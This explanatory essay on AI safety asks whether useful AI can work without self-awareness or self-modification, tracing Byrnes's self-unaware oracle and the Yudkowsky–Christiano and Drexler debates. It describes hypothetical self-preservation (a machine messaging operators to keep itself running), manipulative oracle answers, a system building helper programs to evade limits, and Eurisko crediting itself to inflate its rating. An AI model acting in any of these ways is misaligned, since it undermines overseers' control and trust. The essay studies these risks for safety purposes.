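# Useful AI Without Self-Awareness or Self-Modification

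## What self-awareness and self-modification mean in a machine

A machine is self-aware if it has and uses information about itself. It modifies itself when it changes its own weights (the numbers it learned in training), code, standing instructions or memory in a way that alters its later behaviour. Plenty of useful software does neither. Google Maps compares routes by distance and likely traffic without needing any representation of itself, and it will compare them the same way next week unless its engineers release a new version.

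People who study the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) have argued for more than a decade over whether far more capable systems could remain without self-awareness or self-modification. Such systems are attractive because one with no concept of itself has no obvious way to plan for its own survival, and one that cannot change itself remains the system its developers tested. But some researchers hold that systems gain self-knowledge as they become more competent, or that competition pushes developers to add both properties even if they didn't intend to.

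Self-awareness in the functional sense concerns what a system represents about itself and can use, which is a separate matter from conscious experience. A fuel gauge gives a car information about its own tank, but nobody concludes from this that the car has feelings. The same distinction applies to more elaborate forms of functional self-awareness. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) also makes this distinction, testing whether language models can report on their internal states while leaving open whether they have subjective experience.

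### Models, scaffolds, tools and agents

Most of the systems now in dispute are language models with ordinary software around them. A language model is a neural network whose weights determine how it responds to any given text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers set the weights in stages. In the first stage, prediction training, the model predicts what comes next in an enormous body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. Reinforcement learning, or training by reward, usually follows. The model produces answers, a human rater or an automatic check scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make the kinds of answer that scored well more likely.

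Prediction training rewards a model for continuing documents that people wrote, most of which have nothing to do with the model. Reinforcement learning from human ratings, however, also rewards a model for making accurate statements about itself, as Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) point out in *Taken out of context*.

A trained model on its own only turns text into more text. For longer tasks, developers add a scaffold, an ordinary program that gives the model tools such as a web browser, stores its notes, and calls it repeatedly until the task is done.

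Holden Karnofsky, then of the charity evaluator GiveWell, distinguished tools from agents by what they do with their results, in a passage that *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* quotes at length. Both begin by calculating which action would score best on some measure. A tool then displays the answer and leaves the action to people, while an agent chooses and carries out actions itself in pursuit of a goal. Google Maps is a tool, but a self-driving car that uses the same calculation is an agent.

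An oracle is a system that only answers questions. The term restricts the system's output but not how the system produces it, which is why the philosopher Nick Bostrom worried that an oracle's answers might manipulate people into asking easier questions. Calling a system an oracle, a tool or an agent doesn't settle whether it represents itself, since a tool can hold a detailed description of its own workings and a simple agent such as a thermostat holds none.

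### Four kinds of self-awareness

The least demanding kind of self-awareness consists of facts about oneself held in the third person. A system's model of the world may include a self-model, a part that represents the system itself, and this part may have no more special status than the part about the Eiffel Tower. *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, an essay proposing a useful system with no concept of "me", describes a hypothetical program running on a supercomputer in Mexico. The program learns from news stories that an AI project is using that supercomputer, but it never connects the project with itself.

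Fluent talk in the first person does not prove that a model is self-aware. Lindsey gives the example of a model that correctly describes itself as "a transformer-based language model" (the transformer is the standard design) because its developers trained it to give that answer. It could do this without inspecting itself.

The program in Mexico lacks self-locating knowledge, which is the knowledge that a thing described in the world is oneself. The philosopher John Perry gives the standard illustration in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979). He followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realized that he was that shopper. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped and rearranged his own cart only when he came to believe "I am making a mess."

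More ordinary facts would not have helped him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) compares the missing piece to the "you are here" arrow on a map, and retells an extreme case from David Lewis. One god lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, while another lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Both know every fact about their world, but neither knows which of the two gods he is.

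Philosophers still dispute how much such cases prove. Ruth Millikan, in *The Myth of the Essential Indexical* (2021), a revised version of a 1990 paper, denies that action in general requires taking account of the relation between a word like "I" and what it refers to. Perry (2022), in *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, maintains that some words of this type are essential in the sense he originally meant. On either view, information about "systems of this type" changes what a machine does only if something connects that information to the machine's own inputs and outputs. The connection might be an explicit thought about "me" or a habit that training has built in.

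Berglund and colleagues apply the idea to language models, with an amnesiac Brad Pitt in place of the shopper. Pitt reads in a newspaper that Brad Pitt needs a daily medicine, but doesn't act on it until he suspects that he is Brad Pitt. Similarly, a model might have learned from papers how developers test models for safety and which answers score well, without applying any of this to its own answers. Berglund and colleagues therefore define a model as situationally aware if it knows in technical detail how developers build, test and release models like it, can recognise which of those stages it is in, and knows that all of this applies to itself. Other writers use the term more loosely to mean a model's knowledge of what it is and whether it is in training, under test or in real use.

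Knowing one's own competence is a separate kind of self-knowledge. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models for their probability of success on each of 1,140 programming tasks, and separately had them attempt the tasks. They measured overconfidence, which is the average predicted success rate minus the actual one, and discrimination, which is how well the predictions separate the tasks a model can solve from those it cannot. A model that gives every task a 60% chance and solves 60% of them has no overconfidence, but it also has no discrimination. Every model in the study was overconfident, but most discriminated better than chance.

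Very little of this requires a sense of self. A separate program with access to a log of past successes and failures could learn to make the same forecasts. If one network both solves the problems and forecasts its success, training it to forecast may change its ability to solve them, as *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes.

Introspection, the most demanding kind of self-awareness, means that a system reports its internal states by accessing them rather than by inferring them from outside descriptions. Lindsey sets four conditions for introspection.

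- The report is accurate.
- It depends causally on the state it describes, so that a different state would have produced a different report.
- That causal path runs inside the network, and not through the model reading back what it has already written.
- The model registers the state as a state of its own before putting it into words.

To test for this, Lindsey recorded a model's internal activity on text in capital letters, subtracted its activity on a control text, and added the difference back in while asking the model whether it noticed an injected thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named injected concepts about 20% of the time. The experiment gives good evidence of a causal link between state and report but, as Lindsey acknowledges, only indirect support for the fourth condition.

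Researchers do not always distinguish these kinds of self-awareness. *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) ranks situational awareness in five levels, from a system recognising that it is an AI to predicting its own behaviour and reasoning about its own limits. This ranking suggests a fixed order, but it is hard to see why there should be one, since a model could predict its failures well and still have no information about who built it or whether it is being tested. A review of the experimental literature, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), criticises studies for conflating calibration, memorisation, consistent behaviour and true self-modelling. For instance, a model that recognises a public test may have memorised it. Evidence that a model has one kind of self-awareness is therefore weak evidence that it has another.

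### Grades of self-modification

Self-modification varies by what changes and whether the change lasts. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) represents an agent at time *t* as a pair, *A*ₜ = (*θ*ₜ, *Σ*ₜ), where *θ* is the weights and *Σ* is the scaffold. The scaffold has four parts: prompts (the standing instructions), memory, tools, and control logic (the code that decides what runs when). The agent also has a temporary state outside this pair, such as the current conversation and half-finished plans, which normally disappears when the task ends. A chatbot that takes a correction halfway through a conversation has changed only its temporary state. It has modified itself if the correction leaves *θ* or *Σ* different the next time it runs.

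| What changes | Who usually starts the change | Who or what usually approves it |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | The system, in the course of its work | Often nobody; a user may read or delete entries later |
| Standing instructions | A developer or user; in self-editing agents, the system | A person, or a score on trial tasks |
| Scaffold code | A developer; in self-editing agents, the system, inside a loop that people set up | Automatic tests, or a person who reads the code |
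| Weights | The developer, who launches a training run | The developer, after evaluations |
| Design of a successor | The developer, with AI doing some of the work | The developer, who decides what to train and release |

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) rates risk along a similar scale, from medium for an agent that writes new skills into a library, to high for one that edits its own standing instructions, to very high for updates to the weights. Its medium-risk example is Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft and stores small programs it has written and tested for later use. Voyager adds to its library without changing its language model.

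A model with frozen weights is still part of a changing system if it can rewrite the code around it. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) warns against treating frozen weights as sufficient evidence that a system's abilities will level off.

Ren and colleagues also separate direct from indirect change. An agent changes itself directly when it rewrites its own instructions, and indirectly when its answers become training data that a separate algorithm uses to update its weights. *SIA* (2026) combines the two routes, adding weight updates to a loop that already edits the scaffold.

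Self-modifying systems differ in how their changes are approved. In the early 1980s, the program EURISKO rewrote its own problem-solving rules but relied heavily on its user to judge the results and discard the bad ones. The Gödel machine, a theoretical design that Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 2003, approves its own changes. It may rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for rewrites, but only after proving that the change will raise its expected future reward. Present-day coding agents fall between these two. The agents in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) keep a fixed model and store their scaffold as a repository of source code, so a reviewer can inspect each edit before the new version is used. The reviewer can see what an edit does to the code but cannot establish by inspection that the edited agent is more capable.

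Designing a successor is only a borderline case on the scale, because the designer need not change. In 1966 the mathematician I. J. Good imagined machines that design more capable machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". This is recursive improvement, a loop in which AI helps to make better AI. In principle, it could run through a long series of systems without any of them altering itself.

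### Four combinations

Neither property entails the other, and each of the four possible combinations has a plain example.

| | Does not modify itself | Modifies itself |
|---|---|---|
| **No self-awareness** | A fixed route planner | An evolving population of programs |
| **Self-awareness** | A fixed language model that can state its name and limits | A coding agent that knows and edits its own scaffold |

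The fixed language model stays in its cell even though it is replaced every few months, because its maker does the replacing. In the evolving population, programs mutate at random, those that score best survive to be copied, and no program holds any description of itself or of the process. A reader of *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* made the same point about biological evolution, which has no concept of itself but has produced organisms that evolve faster than their ancestors did. The population example works only if "the system" means the whole population together with its selection rule, since a single program is only kept or discarded.

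The table shows that self-awareness and self-modification are independent in principle, but in practice self-awareness makes self-modification more efficient, even where it is not required. Blind mutation wastes most of its attempts, while a coding agent that can read its own scaffold and has some idea where it tends to fail can target its edits.

The dispute over useful AI without either property comes down to two questions. Can a system with no more self-awareness or power to change itself than a route planner do the work people want from advanced AI, such as finding medicines or writing large programs? If so, would it stay that way as its developers and users made ordinary improvements to it?

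## The case for a useful system that has no concept of itself

In July 2019, Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who now researches AI safety, proposed a design for an AI system with no representation of its own existence. In *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, which he labelled preliminary brainstorming, he argued that such a system could invent new technology. He thought developers could build it by continuing with methods they already used, and that it would be about as safe as anyone could hope for. Byrnes has since withdrawn or revised much of the argument, partly because of objections that readers raised within days.

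### Predict the world, then query the prediction

The first step is to train a system to predict a huge body of data, such as everything on the internet. To predict the next frames of a video of a falling rock, for example, the system has to represent the fact that rocks stop when they reach the ground. Byrnes expected enough text and video to produce a world-model covering medicine, engineering and human behaviour.

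The second step restricts what this world-model contains. Byrnes calls a system self-unaware if its world-model has no special label for the system itself, its parts or its effects. The model may include the system's hardware, but only in the same way as any other computer. A reinforcement learning agent is not self-unaware, because it represents "its own actions" as a separate category. To enforce the restriction, Byrnes suggested that programmers mark some variables as world-model and others as self-knowledge, and formally verify that the two never mix.

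The third step is the query. If the operators want a cure for cancer, they use a simple program to search the world-model for scenarios in which someone finds one within ten years. The program selects the scenario to which the world-model assigns the highest probability. That scenario might describe a university scientist who combines immune therapy X with blood therapy Y. The program writes it to disk and stops, and people test the combination themselves.

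An agent, by contrast, looks for the action *a* with the best expected outcome, so its model of the world needs a slot for *a*, which it fills with one option after another. A commenter on *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* argued that Byrnes's design is safe because it lacks this slot. On this view, storing the sentence "I am running on this specific computer" in the system's memory would not make it an agent, but choosing its words for their predicted consequences would, whether or not it stored that sentence.

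Asking for the least improbable scenario also steers the answer towards methods that people would plausibly use, a point Byrnes developed in a follow-up post, *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety*. A superintelligent biologist with alien motives might "cure" Alzheimer's disease by exploiting a loophole in the definition of a cure, but a prediction of what human researchers will find should reflect both what works and what humans want.

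Writing a good query is difficult. Byrnes suggested that operators of a text predictor such as OpenAI's GPT-2 could write the start of a sentence about scientists discovering a cure for cancer in 2030 and let the model finish it. But the most likely ending is whatever a journalist or novelist would write, and confident reports of cancer cures far outnumber actual cures. Byrnes acknowledged in the follow-up that a text predictor naturally reproduces what a fallible person would say. He proposed marking the most reliable training documents so that operators could ask for equally reliable text.

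### The supercomputer in Mexico

Suppose the predictor on the supercomputer in Mexico keeps read-only access to the internet between queries. It returns the cancer therapy, the therapy works, and newspapers run many stories about the Self-Unaware AI Oracle in Mexico. The system now has to predict those stories too, so its world-model comes to include the machine, its location, its operators, and the kinds of answers it gives. The data might even include the system's own source code.

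According to Byrnes, none of this leads the system to think "that is me". It models the machine in Mexico by the same rules it would apply to a machine in Norway, and its world-model has no entry for "me" that it could match to either one. Its model of the machine is also imperfect, because a perfect model would have to simulate the machine, including the machine's simulation of itself, and so on without end. The system might well predict one answer from the machine in Mexico and then give a different one.

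The operators next ask for a cure for Alzheimer's disease. The most likely scenario for finding one may now be that the scientists in Mexico learn of a treatment from their oracle, so the system has to predict what the oracle would answer. Byrnes warned that if the world-model wrongly represented the oracle as manipulative, the system would output a manipulative answer simply because it predicted one. He thought such a specific error very unlikely, but proposed avoiding the problem by asking for a scenario in which a group with no access to any AI oracle finds the cure.

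*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) develops the same precaution for large language models. Conditioning means choosing what the model continues, with the aim of making it predict the work of humans rather than that of malign AIs. The problem is more pressing than it was in 2019, because present-day training text contains more evidence that AI systems will take part in the next big discovery. The paper describes conditioning as the safest known way to obtain "human-level and slightly superhuman capabilities" from such models. The method seems inherently limited to about that level, because the further an answer lies beyond what people could have found, the less probable it is as a prediction of human work.

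### Why Byrnes expected no manipulation or self-preservation

Byrnes's argument for safety is that some harmful plans require a system to represent itself. To manipulate its operators, a system must represent how its own output would make them react in a way that leads to a result it favours. To prevent its own shutdown, it must represent a particular machine as the one it depends on. A self-unaware system may have an accurate account of how people react to oracles, but it cannot represent the fact that it is about to give them an answer. In *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, Byrnes concluded that manipulation, deception, self-preservation and self-copying all seemed to be ruled out.

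He did find one way an answer could mislead. The least improbable route to a world without cancer might be a plague that kills everyone, and the output might omit the plague as an irrelevant detail. He thought operators could guard against this by rejecting scenarios with extremely small probabilities and by asking how a therapy would affect lifespan or the environment. The system would have no motive to distort its answers. But this safeguard depends on operators asking the right questions about treatments that no human had thought of.

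The system could also help to improve systems of its own type. The operators would describe it in the third person and ask how scientists might improve such a system. They could also record it performing a calculation and feed the recording back in as ordinary data. The system would treat the question like one about solar cells, and engineers would make the changes. Byrnes expected this kind of recursive improvement, which involves no self-modification, to be slower than having a system rewrite itself, but probably fast enough.

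Byrnes acknowledged that the design has two drawbacks. It needs a person to act on every answer, and it appears to be incompatible with reinforcement learning, which many researchers saw as the path to very capable systems. He replied that prediction alone had already made GPT-2 impressively capable, that the internet offered vastly more data, and that the oracle could eventually help people design a safe agent. Most of today's leading models began as predictors but have also been trained with reinforcement learning, so they are not examples of his design.

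### The examples he withdrew

Byrnes first claimed that any system is self-unaware if it takes an input, performs a deterministic computation (one with no random steps) and gives an output. He reasoned that a function has the same value wherever a computer calculates it, and even if no computer ever does. A commenter pointed out that a traditional reinforcement learning agent, Byrnes's own example of a self-aware system, can also run as a deterministic program. Byrnes added the condition that the computation receive no further input from its environment, and later withdrew the claim. The claim fails because a function can contain a description of the computer that calculates it, just as a book can correctly state who printed it.

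The other withdrawn example was Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far and gives more weight to the shorter ones. No real computer could run it, so Byrnes imagined a hypercomputer that could. He was certain that its best model of the internet would not include the statement "I am a hypercomputer running Solomonoff induction".

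The commenter agreed that this might be true, but for a reason mostly unrelated to self-awareness. Solomonoff induction's hypotheses are all computable programs, and it isn't computable itself, so it can't be one of them. Byrnes answered that a system can have a sense of self without a perfect self-model, as people do. It might believe only that it is a predictive model and probably runs on some hardware, and then look through the news for likely projects.

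He later decided that he had asked about the wrong thing. The hypercomputer selects a program, and that program makes the predictions. He wrote in his correction that whether the selected program represents itself is "not so obvious". The same question applies to neural networks. The training algorithm is short and contains no self-model, but the billions of weights it produces might.

### Why a self-model is hard to rule out

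The same commenter mainly objected to the premise that anyone could build a self-unaware oracle. A system can often predict events in the world more accurately if it represents itself as one of the things that affect them, so training for accuracy may favour a self-model. The commenter thought that Byrnes's two remaining examples, a descendant of GPT-2 and a predictor modelled on the human neocortex, could both turn out self-aware, and that the second sounded like a description of humans, who are self-aware. The commenter accepted that a self-unaware oracle would probably be safe, but saw no way to tell in advance whether training would produce one.

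A later post by Byrnes himself, *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* (2021), gives an example that supports the objection. A system predicts share prices while people secretly watch its predictions. They buy when it keeps expecting a price to rise, which pushes the price up, but do nothing when it expects a fall. Its predictions of a rise therefore come true more often, and it gradually stops predicting falls. One remedy Byrnes lists is to tell the system what people have learned from its predictions, so that it can find the true explanation for the rises, which refers to the predictor itself.

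In 2019 he answered the objection by separating two kinds of information. To steer events, a system needs to know both what it does ("I wrote '0' into register X") and what follows from it (programmers read register X and change their behaviour). Another commenter had considered removing the information about consequences by taking anything the system had influenced out of the training data, but doubted that this could work. The commenter had once worked for a company that sold advertising insights and stripped personal details from its records to meet the European legal standard. Staff later found they could still narrow a customer's identity to about three people.

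Byrnes agreed that cleaning the data would be very hard and proposed cutting off the system's self-knowledge instead. The world-model could contain everything about how people respond to oracles, but engineers would keep the record of the system's own operations out of it. He regarded this as a hardware and software security problem.

Byrnes illustrated this with an idealised construction. Engineers define a vast collection of possible world-models, none of which contains an item labelled "me" or "my actions". A simple controller gives each model an equal probability and works through the data, raising the probability of the models that predict the next bit correctly and lowering that of the rest. After processing 100,000 years of video and every document ever written, it outputs the best model. Byrnes called this example possible but not realistic, and said he was still trying to understand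 whether a strong world-model could have such a separation.

His construction depends on labels, but nobody labels a neural network's internal variables "world" or "self", so the formal check that Byrnes wanted could not be applied. In *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*, he similarly remarked that nobody knows what a 200-layer network might be calculating in its hundredth layer, and he preferred predictors with explicit variables. Removing the label "me" would not be enough in any case. If some group of weights tracks the predictor's own tendencies and adjusts its predictions to suit, that group functions as a self-model.

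John Maxwell was more optimistic in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic* (2019), arguing that learning algorithms treat data about themselves like any other data and that a special sense of self would probably need special code. *Predictions & Self-awareness* supports this view with the mirror test, in which researchers observe whether an animal recognises its reflection. An animal that passes has matched its reflection to an inborn sense of self, which evolved for self-preservation. A predictor has no inborn sense of self to match to a description of itself that it finds in its data.

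Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who comments as evhub, replied to Maxwell that training favours simple models. If fitting the data requires a predictor to model itself, its weights hold the same information twice, once in the machinery that makes its predictions and once in its description of that machinery. A model that used one copy for both would be simpler. Maxwell compared this to expecting a file-compression program to compress its own source code unusually well because it "already knows about itself". Hubinger answered that training produces nearly all of the machinery a modern predictor uses, so there is no separate, hand-written part that does the predicting.

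Hubinger's argument works only if the data describe the predictor closely enough to make the duplication wasteful. Newspaper stories about a supercomputer in Mexico are unlikely to be that detailed, but a large body of the system's own past answers might be. In the same discussion, Byrnes doubted that systems would be self-unaware by default. He thought that a system that knowably stayed self-unaware as it became more capable would be a giant leap for AI safety.

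### Whether third-person facts can add up to "that is me"

Byrnes was also confident for a more general reason, which he compared to David Hume's argument that statements about what is the case never entail statements about what ought to be. Byrnes claimed that one similarly cannot derive a first-person perspective from any amount of third-person information. If he was right, a predictor could train on the whole internet without ever recognising itself in it.

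This has good support as a claim about logic. Besides the shopper with the torn sack of sugar, Perry's 1979 paper describes a man who wrote a hiker's guide to a wilderness area and is now lost there, standing beside a lake. He correctly believes that the best way out from that lake is to take a certain trail up the mountain. He wants to leave and the trail is in front of him, but he doesn't move until he comes to believe that this is the lake and that is the trail.

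Perry's example supports Byrnes's case for systems that only answer questions. The guidebook's author cannot find his own way home, but his book is still just as useful to other hikers. A system that acts, however, is in the author's position. A robot with the whole guide in its memory would also be stuck at the lake until something connected the map to its camera and wheels.

David Lewis's "Attitudes De Dicto and De Se" (1979) imagines two gods who know every fact about their world but not which god each of them is. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Lewis concluded that some beliefs are about one's own place in the world rather than what the world is like, and that to hold such a belief is to ascribe a property to oneself, such as living on the tallest mountain. Either god could answer any question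 about the mountains, the manna or the thunderbolts, but neither could knowingly obey an order addressed to the god on the tallest mountain. A system that only answers questions could therefore know every fact about the world without knowing which thing in it is itself. A system that acts could also do without that knowledge, as long as its task never depended on which machine it was.

Lewis suggested that the gods might be ignorant because they see every part of their world equally well, so nothing in their view shows where they are. Perry's shopper, by contrast, had evidence that varied with his own movements, since the trail of sugar grew thicker with each trip he made around the counter. A machine gets similar evidence whenever its data vary with its own processing. A text predictor composes an answer word by word and takes each word it has produced as input for the next. If it is online,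 its published answers also turn up in later news. Byrnes mentioned a subtler source, the race condition, a fault in which the timing of hardware events changes a program's result.

Another weakness of the comparison with Hume is that his gap applies only to deduction. People acquire moral views through upbringing and feeling, without deducing them from facts. Training doesn't use deduction either, but changes the weights in whatever direction reduces error. If the system predicts better when it treats one machine in its data as the source of its own outputs, training can instil that habit even though no premise entails it.

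Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever reject the idea that first-person belief has a special role in action. In *The Inessential Indexical* (2013), they treat Perry's shopper as an ordinary case of failing to recognise one thing under two descriptions, like believing that Superman can fly and Clark Kent cannot. They also describe an agent whose beliefs and desires are all in the third person. When these favour an action that the agent is able to perform, the agent performs it. A defender of Perry will object that the agent must also believe that the action is its own to perform, but on Cappelen and Dever's account the agent only has to be able to perform it.

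If they are right, an oracle still needs no "I" to be useful, but removing the "I" from an agent gives little protection. Suppose engineers give the machine in Mexico an email account and the goal of keeping the machine in Mexico running. Its world-model predicts that the machine will stay on if a certain message reaches the operators. It can send messages, so it sends this one, defending itself without representing the machine as itself.

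On Perry's view, the machine could defend itself only if it also linked "the machine in Mexico" to its own outputs. Training an agent would tend to create such a link, because an agent that cannot tell which events it controls will fail at most tasks. Byrnes anticipated this problem in a footnote to *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, where he warned that an agent built on his design would immediately start modelling itself and adjusting its behaviour to that model. On both philosophical positions, his proposal is strongest when applied as he first intended, to a system that only answers questions and has no goals in the world.

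### How Byrnes changed his mind

Byrnes stopped relying on the absence of a self-concept sixteen days after the original proposal. His *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety* superseded that proposal and called isolating the world-model from information about itself "entirely unnecessary". He now looked for safety in how developers train and use the predictor, proposing that they fix all the training data in advance, freeze the model after training, allow it only to answer questions, and ask only about a world without advanced AI. He also suspected that withholding information about its own workings would make a predictor worse, because it seems useful for a system to know how it came to believe something.

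He became less sure of the revised argument within the same month. In *Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions*, he considered a predictor whose environment reacts to its outputs. He argued that if the system builds these interactions into its world-model, it can begin to give manipulative answers instead of pure predictions.

By 2021 he regarded the term "self-awareness" as his first and biggest mistake. He explained in *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* that he had wanted to exclude any step in a computation that happens because of its anticipated effects outside the algorithm. He illustrated the difference with a predictor that receives its own internal activity as extra data to predict. This system has a good deal of information about itself, but it may treat that activity as one more thing to predict, without trying to change what it will see next.

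Byrnes also gave up the idea of a perfect barrier like Hume's. Some people suspect that the universe is a computer simulation, and a few of them may occasionally try to influence whoever is running it. If they were right about the simulation, those running it would see a process that had dealt only with its own world suddenly start trying to affect theirs. He still thought a pure predictor was less likely to do this, since it gains nothing from this in training, but he admitted that he had no rigorous argument.

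He had also come to believe that artificial general intelligence, a system with abilities as broad as a person's, probably requires reinforcement learning. In his later work, the predictor is one component of an agent that plans and pursues rewards, and he expects such an agent to be dangerously misaligned by default. He wrote that even proving the predictor harmless would be only an "infinitesimal step" towards showing that the whole agent was harmless.

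## The case for progress without self-modifying systems

Byrnes expected his oracle to help engineers build better oracles without changing itself. That idea doesn't depend on the system lacking a self-concept, and two other writers made it central to their proposals. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), described a single powerful system whose builders stop it from changing itself. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, argued that many separate AI systems could together improve AI without any of them changing itself.

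### A known algorithm on a very large computer

Yudkowsky set out his version in *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital. He imagines that the first AI powerful enough to transform the world's situation runs on algorithms people understand. Its advantage comes from hardware, perhaps a computing cluster the size of Google's or Amazon's. It might work out how proteins fold and then design nanotechnology. Its builders monitor its processes and every problem it tries to solve, and they do not let it improve itself.

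Several safety problems would become much simpler if AI systems could not modify themselves. One is ensuring reflective stability, which means that a system would keep its goals and safeguards when given the chance to rewrite itself. For example, if builders want a system to switch off on command, they have only one version to check when it can't edit its own code, but when it can, they also need some assurance that every later version will switch off.

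Ontology identification is also easier if a system cannot modify itself. This is the problem of finding which parts of the system's world-model correspond to the things its goals are about. Builders who want a system to make diamonds have to locate "carbon atom" in its model, and they would have to find it again if the system rebuilt its model around a different way of describing matter. Dangerous abilities are also easier to limit. If builders leave out a detailed model of human psychology, a system that cannot extend itself is less likely to acquire one.

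A system that cannot modify itself forgoes whatever capability it could have gained by improving itself. Nobody knows how large that gain is or how early it comes. If it is small until late in the process, a careful project with a lot of hardware could reach a decisive level of ability first. If it is large and early, the careful project might fall behind despite any reasonable amount of effort or coordination. Partly for this reason, MIRI did not restrict its research to systems that cannot modify themselves.

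Builders also cannot prevent a system from modifying itself just by intending to. People cannot edit the parts of their brains that do arithmetic, but they wanted to do arithmetic differently, so they invented calculators. Yudkowsky says this happened because people look for any means to their ends and don't always think the way they want to. An AI system with a similar gap between how it thinks and how it aims to think might write a helper program on some computer it can reach and do part of its thinking there. The helper would in effect be new scaffolding, so the system would have modified itself without changing its weights.

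Arbital warns that constant supervision would catch most such cases but might miss some. A better protection would be to build a system that already thinks much as it would choose to think. Builders would need some theory of reflective stability to do that, so the theory is still necessary, though the design makes it less urgent.

### Whether self-modification differs from AI designing AI

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, objected in a comment on the Arbital entry that he saw no meaningful difference between self-modification and AI systems doing AI design. Researchers already build AI with powerful software, and he expected that software to improve until human involvement no longer helped. The character of the tools determines whether these improvements leave people with more or less understanding and control of the resulting systems. It makes no difference whether a tool is working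 on itself or on something else.

Christiano looked for a scenario in which the difference would matter. A system might design new systems of its own accord, and these might be uncontrolled. But its makers would already have lost control by then, because their AI would be doing something they did not want. A cautious project might also accidentally produce an internal rival that grew too fast to contain. Christiano thought this required an extreme view of how quickly AI could take off. Otherwise, he regarded a ban on self-improvement as one more plan to build inefficient AI and coordinate against anyone who used something better. He expected such plans to fail unless the world became convinced that the situation was dire.

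Yudkowsky replied that an uncontrolled successor was the kind of scenario that worried him. He wanted to rule out changes that make important parts of a system so hard to understand that existing methods of inspection and control stop working. He thought that AI systems would be good at making such changes but no help in controlling the results. A known-algorithm system is worth building if advanced AI becomes possible before these changes bring a huge advantage. A large organisation could then forgo these changes without falling behind a smaller, less careful one.

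His main example was Eurisko, the program that rewrote its own problem-solving rules. The Stanford computer scientist Douglas Lenat conceived it in 1976. Lenat's previous program, AM, had explored mathematics using a fixed set of heuristics, or rules of thumb. Johnson (1984) recounts in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* that AM started from 115 concepts in set theory and reached arithmetic and prime numbers. After about 200 discoveries it began to run out of good ideas, defining such things as numbers that are both odd and even. The share of its ideas that were good fell from 62.5% to less than 10%. Lenat had written the heuristics for sets, and they worked poorly for numbers. When he added some new ones by hand, the share rose only slightly.

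Lenat stored Eurisko's heuristics in the same form as its other concepts so the program could apply heuristics to heuristics. In *EURISKO*, his 1983 account of the program, he reports that at first, simple edits to a heuristic's code almost always produced a useless or harmful rule. He solved the problem by designing a new language that divided each heuristic among dozens of labelled slots, so that a small edit usually gave a meaningful variant. He also stored the program's main control loop in a form it could edit, but he reports that its attempts to do so "always resulted in bugs".

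The program's best-known success came in 1981 at the national championship of Traveller, a war game in which players design a fleet of ships on a budget of a trillion credits. Eurisko fought about 10,000 simulated battles, revising its fleet and its design rules. It settled on 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, and won easily. It won again the next year under different rules. Johnson writes that Lenat left the program running each night and weeded out its mistakes in the morning. Lenat gave himself 60% of the credit for the victory and Eurisko 40%.

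In one run, Lenat noticed that the program's rating of a new heuristic kept rising, though the heuristic did no useful work. It searched for the most highly rated concepts and entered its own name as their creator.

Eurisko fits Yudkowsky's description well, since Lenat had to deal with the problems of control himself. But it is weak evidence about later systems, because it represented its users' interests only crudely and could hardly have helped protect them, while a current language model can often read a rule and explain that the rule games the score.

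Christiano was not convinced either. He agreed that researchers can test automatically whether a new AI design performs better, but may have to ask a person whether it is safe. If human judgement is slow, expensive or inadequate, people will have a comparative advantage in safety work, but it doesn't follow that AI will contribute nothing. He also accepted that many quick rounds of design make control harder, because a failure in one round carries over into the next, but he saw this as a difference of degree. If people can control one year's AI systems, he argued, the help those systems give with design does not make it much harder to control the following year's systems.

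### Research as a set of services

Like Christiano, Drexler thought the important process was AI systems designing AI. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he concluded that self-modifying systems have no natural role in that process. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who discussed the work with Drexler, notes in *Comments on CAIS* that Drexler had taken a similar position on nanotechnology, advocating precise manufacturing over machines that copy themselves.

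Drexler's model is called Comprehensive AI Services. A service is a task performed for a client, such as translating a letter or designing a chip, and it typically has a limited scope and a definite end. The services are comprehensive because one of them is developing new services. If no existing system can do a job, the development services produce one that can. The collection can therefore do anything a general AI system could, although no single member has general abilities.

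The argument that such a collection could improve AI itself assumes that advances in AI will gradually automate all human tasks. The parts of AI research that people still do by hand are human tasks, so AI would gradually automate those too. Drexler points out that these parts are only loosely connected and that none requires competence in everything. By 2017, researchers had used reinforcement learning to discover better network designs and algorithms for adjusting weights, although people still had to define the range of options to search.

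Drexler's list of development tasks suggests how one cycle of the loop might work. Suppose a hospital wants a better system for translating patients' letters.

1. An adviser service discusses the request with the hospital, asks about anything unclear and proposes a specification.
2. A designer service chooses components and training methods from a shared library.
3. A builder service trains a candidate system on suitable texts.
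4. A tester service measures the quality of the translations, while a separate critic service looks for ways to make the candidate fail.
5. The developers release a version whose weights stay fixed.
6. A monitor service collects errors from every copy in use, and the builder uses them to train the next version.

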